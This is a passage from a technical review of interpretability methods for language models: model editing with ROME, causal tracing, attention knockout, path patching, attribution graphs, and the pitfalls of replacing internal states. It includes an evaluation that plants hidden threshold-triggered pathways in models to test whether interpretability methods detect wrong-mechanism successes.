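| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Also after rewording | Similar subjects still correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before editing | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

"Preferred" means the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Fine-tuning often changed the answers for similar subjects too, while ROME mostly didn't. But a ROME edit works in only one direction. After ROME changes the Space Needle's city, the model still gives the old answer to a prompt about the iconic landmark in Seattle, because that prompt doesn't contain the name ROME used to build its key.

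Meng and colleagues then repeated the edit at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the subject's last token, and generalized best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

This agreement is between two averages, so it doesn't show that a fact traced to layer 5 is easiest to change at layer 5. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly through the MLPs and applied ROME to each at nine of the model's 28 layers. Many traces peaked outside the layers that researchers usually edit in GPT-J, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

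The edits worked whether or not the fact had a strong trace at the edited layer. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers trace strength and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of edit layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the strength of the trace at that layer raised this to 94.8%.

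The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation probably comes from the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer. ROME fails at the last layer because it writes its new value at the end of the subject, and the causal graph has no path from that layer's output there to the prediction. The negative result for tracing still holds, since tracing accounted for only about a fiftieth of the 5.3% of variation that the choice of layer left unexplained. Hase and colleagues also got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and when they scored edits on reworded prompts and similar subjects.

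They then made the editing task more like tracing. They tried to erase the correct answer, strengthen it, bring back the answer the model gave after noise, or force the correct answer when the subject was noisy. Across these tasks and four editing methods, adding tracing results to the choice of layer explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the layer alone. Tracing results and editing success were most closely linked in the last task, which uses the same noisy input as tracing.

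Hase and colleagues suggest that edits succeed in layers with weak traces because an edit can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because every MLP at a position adds to the same sum, the residual stream. ROME searches for a value that produces "Paris" after all later layers have acted on it, so that value can compensate for a "Seattle" that another layer has already written. A successful edit then shows that a layer can control the answer, but since most layers can, it is only weak evidence of where the original fact was.

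In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness. Earlier work had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model as the place where it represents truth. The best edit Wang and Veitch could find for those heads made the model about as truthful as training all the heads did. But the best edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of those edits matched the result of training all the heads.

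Causal tracing still has some practical use. Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the MLPs at the end of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But it doesn't reliably identify a layer for a particular fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, traced the Space Needle's city to layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with another. For the Eiffel Tower, it found layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in".

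Those two Eiffel Tower prompts begin with the same words, so the causal mask makes all the clean states at "Eiffel Tower" identical. The model therefore can't have retrieved the city at different layers of the name in the two prompts. Any difference in the traced layer must come from how the model uses those states at later words, or from the random noise.

Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, selects the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that later studies confirmed the result of Hase and colleagues on more models, and it uses gradients instead of tracing to choose the layer.

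### Attention in the Qwen models

The early tracing results came from GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same pattern holds in other families, using 17 GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and 100 facts that each model knew. When they restored outputs at the end of the subject, the early MLPs stood out in most GPT and LLaMA models. In the Qwen models, attention in the first few layers also had a large effect, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model it stood out more than the MLPs.

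The four DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of a larger model. Restoring early attention has a strong effect in the three built from Qwen, but not in the one built from LLaMA. This suggests that the pattern persists through further training, but the DeepSeek results aren't independent evidence from a fourth model family.

Choe and colleagues also repeated the freezing experiment. For each model, they froze the layer where the restoring effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

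| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the Qwen models depend on their MLPs as much as the others do. Choe and colleagues think the method underestimates the role of attention, because information can take other paths when one layer is frozen. They therefore set the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention greatly reduced this number in most of the Qwen models. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention.

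All three results have a simpler reading. Attention has to bring "Space" to the position of "le" before any MLP there can detect the name "Space Needle". Restoring clean attention outputs supplies the name and removing them blocks it, so both would have large effects even if the MLPs stored every fact. Freezing attention after restoring a state would have much less effect, because the restored state may already contain the full name.

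One of their checks provides partial evidence against this reading. Early attention remained important in the Qwen models even for single-token subjects, whose names don't need assembling. But the positions before the subject are the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so anything a restored attention output adds must come from the subject's own clean state. Restoring can't show whether that addition is a retrieved fact or just another copy of the token that the noise had obscured.

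The division between families has exceptions too. Early attention also stood out when restored in GPT-2 Large and when removed in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP size, number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary, but none of these explained where the effects were concentrated.

### The same site without a causal mask

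In a model with a causal mask, the last subject token is the first position where the whole name is available. This might be the only reason the early site is at that token. Masked diffusion models offer a way to check, because they fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text and let every position attend to every other. In such a model, "Space" can receive information from "le", so the model could combine the name's tokens at either position.

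Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and two autoregressive ones, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All four had an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by the MLPs. In Qwen and Dream, early attention made a secondary contribution, a smaller role than Choe and colleagues give it. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and may have inherited the early site, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch.

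The site therefore doesn't depend on the mask, although it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. This is possibly because the last token of a name is often a good place to identify it, with or without the mask. As in the work of Hase and colleagues, the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trial.

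In a further study of LLaDA, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored different combinations of early components. Restoring the first layer's attention together with the MLPs of the next eight layers gave a recovery of 0.943, about the same as restoring the whole early block (0.936). Restoring either part alone recovered less. This supports the view that attention first gathers the name and the MLPs then process it, an order that would also explain the results in Qwen.

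## How are the connections between positions tested?

Restoring the state of "le" at layer 5 may bring back "Seattle", but it doesn't show how the information got from there to the last position. In GPT-2 small, 84 routes lead from h_4^(5) to h_7^(12), and the patch changes what all of them carry at once. Seven of these routes go directly from position 4 to position 7, one for each remaining layer, and the other 77 pass through "is" or "in".

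To tell the routes apart, researchers intervene on arrows instead of states. They can delete an arrow, so that one position can't attend to another, or change the value it carries while leaving the other arrows from the same state unchanged.

### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues delete arrows with attention knockout, which works like an extra causal mask. To stop one position from attending to another in a layer, they set the score between them to minus infinity in every head, and softmax divides the blocked position's weight among the others. For example, if three positions have scores of 0, 1 and 2, blocking the second changes their weights from 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to 0.12, 0 and 0.88. A knockout therefore also amplifies the remaining contributions, by a lot if the blocked position had most of the weight.

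Attention knockout tests whether a model needs a direct connection between two positions, whereas causal tracing is used to find states that contain enough information to restore an answer. Geva and colleagues applied attention knockout to 1,209 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to either the subject or the other words, in a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the model.

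Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%, for example from 0.5 to 0.2. Blocking the other words, which express the relation ("is in downtown"), reduced it by 35 to 45%. This effect came in earlier layers than the subject's, whether the prompt named the subject before or after the relation.

Geva and colleagues also let the last position read only one of the subject tokens. The prediction usually survived if that was the subject's last token, and lost 50 to 100% of its probability if it wasn't. This fits the early site in the tracing experiments, and also indicates that the information goes directly from there to the last position.

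Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to the subject, because many prompts begin with the subject and blocking the first position damages the prediction whatever word is there. When the last position could always attend to the first, the largest drop for the subject was 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The first token's value vector is often small, so blocking it probably does harm mainly by increasing the other attention weights.

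A small effect from a knockout is hard to interpret because the information may have reached the last position in an earlier layer, or may travel through a position in between. Geva and colleagues block the connection in several layers at once to reduce the chance that the information has already arrived. In GPT-2 XL, blocking information from the relation tokens in only one layer had no noticeable effect, so they suggest that the model processes this information over several layers.

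### Three steps of factual recall

From these results and some further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall as three steps:

1. Early MLPs add many properties of the subject to the state at its last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. In higher layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the right property from the subject's state.

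For the first step, they applied the output matrix to the hidden state at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the MLP outputs in ten early layers reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

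For the third step, they applied the output matrix to the attention update at the last position and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, it matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP updates. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the match rate for attention updates to 30.2%. When the last position could attend only to the first position, the rate was zero, so few of the matches can be accidental.

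Geva and colleagues tested whether extraction by the later attention layers depends on what the MLPs add to the subject's states. They made those attention layers read the subject's states from an early layer, before the MLPs had added much, and the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same with the other positions had a smaller effect, so their information seems to be ready much earlier.

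This partly answers whether "le" contains the city or only the landmark's name, which freezing the MLPs left open. The state contains many properties of the subject, but the correct one ranked only about 1,000th on average among all tokens, so attention does more than pass along the most prominent word. In 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's matrices linked a token of the subject to the answer, for example "iPod" to "Apple", so some facts may be partly stored in attention heads. The test is approximate because it applies the matrices to token embeddings rather than to the states the heads actually read.

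The account also leaves out about a third of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, where no attention update had the answer as its top token.

### Patching one route at a time

A knockout removes everything an arrow carries. Path patching replaces it with what the arrow would carry on another prompt. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method for pairs of attention heads, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes. (These Wang and colleagues are not the group that inferred causal graphs from time series.)

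Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the idea with a two-layer network that has residual connections. The input x reaches the output by four routes, and they give each route its own copy of x:

```
original:      f1( f0(x)  + x  ) + f0(x)  + x

four copies:   f1( f0(x3) + x2 ) + f0(x1) + x0
```

If all four copies are equal, the two lines give the same result. Changing only x3 alters the route through f0 and then f1. Suppose f0 doubles its input and f1 squares its own, the original input is 1, and the other input is 0.

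| What changes | Output | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 | |
| Everything f0 sends out (x1 and x3) | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | −10 |
| Only what f0 sends to f1 (x3) | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | −8 |
| Only what f0 sends to the output (x1) | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | −2 |

An ordinary patch of f0 gives the difference of 10. Path patching shows that 8 of it passes through f1.

A full language model has far too many routes to copy each one. To test whether one attention head affects another directly, Wang and colleagues use four runs:

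1. Run the original prompt and the altered one, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again. Set the sending head to its output on the altered prompt and freeze every other head at its original output. Save the query, key or value that the receiving head now computes.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with that query, key or value in place, and let everything after it respond normally.

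Freezing the other heads in the second step stops the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. The MLPs are not frozen, so a route from one head to the other through an MLP still counts as direct.

### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small predicts the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The altered prompts used for patching had the same structure but three unrelated names.

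They worked backwards from the prediction. First they looked for heads at "to" that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on down to the names. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. These are the main connections in the example sentence:

| Heads | Read from | Write to | What they pass on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | first "John" | "went" | the word before this one was "John" |
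| Induction heads | "went" | second "John" | "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Duplicate-token heads | first "John" | second "John" | the same |
| S-inhibition heads | second "John" | "to" | which name and position to avoid |
| Name mover heads | "Mary" | "to" | the name "Mary" |

Information about "John" therefore reaches the last position by two routes, both of which pass through the second "John":

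```
"John" → "went" → "John" → "to"
"John" → "John" → "to"
```

The S-inhibition heads, in layers 8 and 9, are named for the sentence's subject (S), John. They change the queries of the name movers in layers 10 and 11. Without this change, the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". An experiment that measured only direct effects on the logits would miss this effect, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend.

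Wang and colleagues also tested what information the S-inhibition heads send. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which either the repeated name or its earlier position was different. Reversing only the position changed a 3.55-logit lead for "Mary" into a 0.99-logit lead for "John". Reversing only the name left "Mary" ahead by 1.77 logits. The heads therefore mainly pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent the name itself.

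If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit implies, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John made errors slightly rarer. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

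### Does the circuit account for the behaviour?

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone still favoured the correct name by 3.10 logits, 87% of the full model's 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test with parts missing. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, although it left out two heads that lower the correct name's logit and the backup heads, which take over when the name movers are disabled. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 logits, so the circuit lacks something that the model can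 use. The circuit also doesn't explain the role of the MLPs. Removing almost any single MLP left the model able to do the task, but removing all the MLPs after the first layer did not.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose a stricter measure. The researcher specifies which routes they think matter, and the program sends a different text through all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the loss on each token shouldn't change.

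They tested the standard account of induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan", so after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" it should predict "athan". According to Elhage and colleagues, a first-layer head records at "athan" that the previous token was "N". At the second "N", an induction head in the next layer uses that record to attend to "athan" and copy it. The table gives the share of the two induction heads' effect explained by such routes. In the last column, the hypothesis also includes contributions from the other first-layer heads, as long as they don't bring in tokens from elsewhere in the text.

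| Input to the induction heads | Standard account | With more first-layer heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 64% | 86% |
| Query | 49% | 73% |
| Key | 53% | 56% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

The standard account was correct about which heads were involved, but it explained only 28% of what they did on ordinary text, on a scale where 0% is as wrong as claiming that the induction heads don't matter. The keys improved least, which suggests that they also contain information from further back than the previous token. A longer match would be useful because two shared words are better evidence of a repetition than one.

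### Merging positions gives the wrong arrows

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time, so researchers have developed automatic methods that score every connection in a model. Running a separate patch for each connection would be too slow. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effect from a gradient:

```
effect of an edge  ≈  (altered value - original value) · gradient of the output
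```

These methods usually add up a connection's scores over all positions, as if it had the same role at each one. Haklay and colleagues identify two errors that result. If a connection has an effect of +5 at one position and −5 at another, the total is zero and the connection seems irrelevant. A connection with an effect of 2 at each of seven positions gets a total of 14 and outranks one with an effect of 10 at a single position, even if only that position matters for the task.

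To see how common cancellation is, researchers ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in two ways, one that lets opposite effects cancel and one that doesn't. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%. Rankings made with the same method from different sets of examples differed by only 3.9%, so most of the disagreement isn't sampling noise. The figures for the second error were similar, at 17.5% and 3.6%.

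Their own method scores the query, key and value edges separately for each pair of positions. It changes one of these vectors, recalculates the head's output exactly, including the softmax, and uses the gradient only to estimate how that output affects the prediction. This avoids relying on the tiny derivative that occurs when a head has given nearly all of its weight to one token, but later layers may still respond in ways that the gradient doesn't predict.

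The position-aware circuits matched the model's behaviour as well as the older circuits that ignore positions, with far fewer edges, on a task where the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Some of this reduction follows from how the circuits are defined, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include each of its edges at every position.

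Prompts of different lengths make this approach harder, since position 5 may be a verb in one sentence and part of a name in another. Haklay and colleagues group tokens by their role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could produce these groupings automatically, and when its input included which tokens most influenced the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as good as those based on human groupings. But the roles must appear in the same order in every prompt.

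Researchers can also use correlations to shortlist connections for testing. In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) ran a small experiment on GPT-2 small. They looked for pairs of states whose patching effects rose and fell together across prompts, then patched the pairs to measure how strongly one state influenced the other. The influence score averaged 0.373 for the pairs with the highest correlations and 0.122 for random pairs. But the results were less consistent when they tested whether the second state carried the first one's effect to the output, so correlated pairs still need to be tested.

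### Attribution graphs

An attention head or a hidden state can contain many unrelated pieces of information, so even a correct circuit of heads may reveal little about what information passes between them. Anthropic's attribution graphs use smaller nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units are called features, and only about a hundred are active at each position. Many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the need to write a word beginning with D.

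With these features in place of the MLPs, the largest version for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. That isn't close enough to explain individual answers. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the remaining errors back in, and hold the attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation at the values they had in the original model. The outputs then match exactly, and the input to each feature becomes a simple sum:

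```
input to feature t  =  Σ_s  a_s · w_(s→t)
```

Here a_s is the activity of an earlier feature s, and w_(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t through the frozen attention weights and the residual stream. The sum also includes the token embeddings and the error terms. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 contributes 3 to the sum. Each term is an arrow in the attribution graph. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the program keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

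For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model wrote "DAG". The graph showed three main paths to this answer, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The paths passed through features for writing the words' first letters in the right order.

These arrows are calculated from the replacement network, whereas path patching tests the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked the graphs by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model. The graphs predicted the effects reasonably well a few layers above the change, but much less well many layers above it. Error terms also leave gaps in the graphs, because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model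 to refuse.

A larger drawback of freezing attention is that the graph includes what an earlier position supplies through its value, but not how keys and queries determine where the model attends. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to this answer, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly showed only that the model answered "B" because "B" appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

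### Explaining where a head attends

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Queries and keys are linear functions of hidden states, so if we write both states as sums of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

```
score  =  Σ_a Σ_b  (query feature a)ᵀ W_QK (key feature b)
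```

The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A large term for features a and b means that the head attends to positions with feature b when the current position has feature a. The full formula also has bias and error terms.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one group of heads had already marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" but left the values unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so other heads had apparently been compensating.

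For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to a feature that marks correct answers. Weakening this feature at answer B and adding it to A or C supported that explanation.

The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to "Sally" because something lowered the score of a competing name. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Kamath and colleagues also had to switch to features of the whole residual stream, which makes the arrows through the MLPs less exact than in the original graphs.

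Other groups are working on the same gap. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that include attention as a type of node. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, such as one for word categories.

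All of these explanations concern particular prompts, and a head may do something different on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. One head, which earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line, also linked the two halves of years such as 1776 and the fragments of long words. The head that picked out correct answers turned out to have the more general role of finding whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat. The labels in the indirect-object circuit may be just as narrow, since Wang and colleagues derived them from 15 sentence patterns and their mirror images.

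A third head tended to attend to the item that doesn't belong. It was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. This pattern was hard to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". The attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08 when Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", so the word itself didn't show why the later head attended to it.

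## When does replacing a state give the wrong explanation?

If restoring the layer-5 state of "le" brings back "Seattle", the replacement caused the change in that run. Someone who wants to explain the model, and not just control its answer, must also infer that GPT-2 normally relies on this state to recall the city. That inference can be wrong even if the experiment contained no mistakes.

### States that depend on each other

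Suppose two attention heads in the same layer, A and B, each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the result Y also falls from 1 to 0. The table shows what happens when we replace only A. Replacing only B gives the same numbers.

| How Y depends on the heads | Gain from restoring A | Loss from corrupting A | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are needed: Y = A × B | 0 | 1 | +1 |
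| Either is enough: Y = the larger of A and B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each adds half: Y = A/2 + B/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The total effect is 1 in every row, but the separate gains add up to 0 if both heads are needed and to 2 if either is enough, because each head then gets full credit. The separate losses are wrong in the opposite direction, adding up to 2 if both heads are needed and to 0 if either is enough.

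The interaction in the last column is the loss minus the gain. It measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is computing:

```
interaction = Y(clean) - Y(clean, Z corrupted) - Y(corrupted, Z clean) + Y(corrupted)
```

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a limit on its size. (They call the loss, rather than the gain, the "natural indirect effect".)

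```
|interaction|  ≤  change in the component
                  × change in everything that bypasses it
                  × curvature of the later layers
```

In a transformer, the residual stream always carries other contributions past the component. The curvature is zero if the later layers simply add the two changes together. In the example with Y = A × B, the interaction is 1, which is the whole effect, when both heads go from 0 to 1. If a more similar pair of prompts moved them only from 0.5 to 1, the interaction would be 0.25, a third of the total effect.

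To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model by gain and again by loss. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | the same names, swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.92 |
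| Indirect object | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.51 |
| Indirect object | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

This also explains why Vig and colleagues found nearly equal gains and losses for attention heads. Their two prompts were identical except that one used "she" and the other "he".

Interactions are much rarer in the small transformers that researchers compile from known programs to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was zero for every component. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks even if it handles interactions badly.

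### Why the obvious remedies fail

Most circuit studies rank components by how much corrupting them reduces performance. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, this undervalues the name mover head L9H9 (layer and head numbers start at 0). Restoring L9H9 raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head does, but corrupting it lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranks it 12th.

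Ranking by gain removes the interaction but misses other heads. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repeated name or prepare for its detection. All nine rank in the top 26 by loss, but only one ranks in the top 26 by gain. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so when a single head is restored, most of the signals its output would normally combine with are missing.

Using more similar prompts also reduces the interaction. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of using unrelated ones, gain and loss nearly agreed. But all four induction heads, including one that had ranked second, dropped out of the top 26. Both prompts contained the repetition, so comparing them no longer tested how the model detects it.

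Another option is to replace whole groups of heads. This includes interactions between the heads in a group, but 26 heads form about 67 million groups of two or more. In GPT-2 small, corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting only the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, but corrupting them when the circuit is already corrupted raises it by 1.08, because they then push the output towards the wrong name.

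Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the interaction as a separate result. This takes little compute for a single component, because the formula requires only four runs. But the sign of the interaction alone doesn't identify its cause. Heads that detect the repeated name and heads that make the correct name less likely both have positive interactions, for different reasons.

### States the model never reaches

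The noise in causal tracing may put a model into states that no real text produces. Mixing two natural states can do the same. Suppose a model's natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the natural states form a convex region, such mixing is guaranteed to stay inside it only when the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

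Grant and colleagues then measured the problem in language models for three common methods. The first adds the average difference between two classes of states. The second rebuilds a state from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each state by a few active features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a change of coordinates so that swapping some of the new coordinates between prompts has a predicted effect. For each method, they calculated how far the set of replaced states would have to move to match the natural ones. This distance was always greater than the distance between two sets of natural states.

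A patch that copies a whole state inserts a vector from a real run, but the states around it come from a different prompt. Later layers may respond to a combination of states that never occurs in ordinary text.

An unnatural state doesn't distort the explanation if what is unusual about it has no effect on later layers. For example, if those layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 3 to 1 makes no difference, even if no prompt produces the resulting combination of values. Grant and colleagues stress that whether this holds depends on the claim. A change that never affects the output may still alter the layers in between, which matters if the claim is about those layers.

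Their main example of harm is a small network that sorts states of four numbers into classes A and B. It chooses A if the total of its three units is above 0:

```
unit 1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 - 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, h2 - 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, h1 + h2 - h3 - h4)
```

To turn a B state into an A state, they add the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

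| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both changed states give the expected answer, but (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. Someone who checked only the answers would count both as successes. The problem may also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended network with a third class, C, the same changed state still gives A in some contexts, but a context signal of 0.9 changes its answer to C. No natural state gives C at that signal level.

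A patch can also connect two normally unrelated parts of a state. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that Makelov, Lange and Nanda constructed in 2023. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some concept, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, though a nonzero value would affect later layers. Swapping either number between two prompts doesn't change the output. But we can instead swap only the part of the state along the diagonal, where both numbers are equal. Replacing this part of (−1, 0) with the same part of (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second number is now nonzero, which changes the output, so the diagonal looks like the place where the model stores the concept.

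### Tests with a known answer

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway activates only above a threshold that no test prompt reaches, so the models answered those prompts as before. After every patch, they switched the pathways off. If a successful patch then failed, it had depended on the wrong mechanism. They ran 1.4 million patches on two tasks: choosing "is" or "are", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

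Liu and Chen scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Two measures of distance from nearby natural states never scored above 0.62. On the pronoun task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change to the state change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

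Their own detector checks what happens after the patch. It reruns the model while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer:

```
score = (logit difference after the patch - logit difference with the limits)
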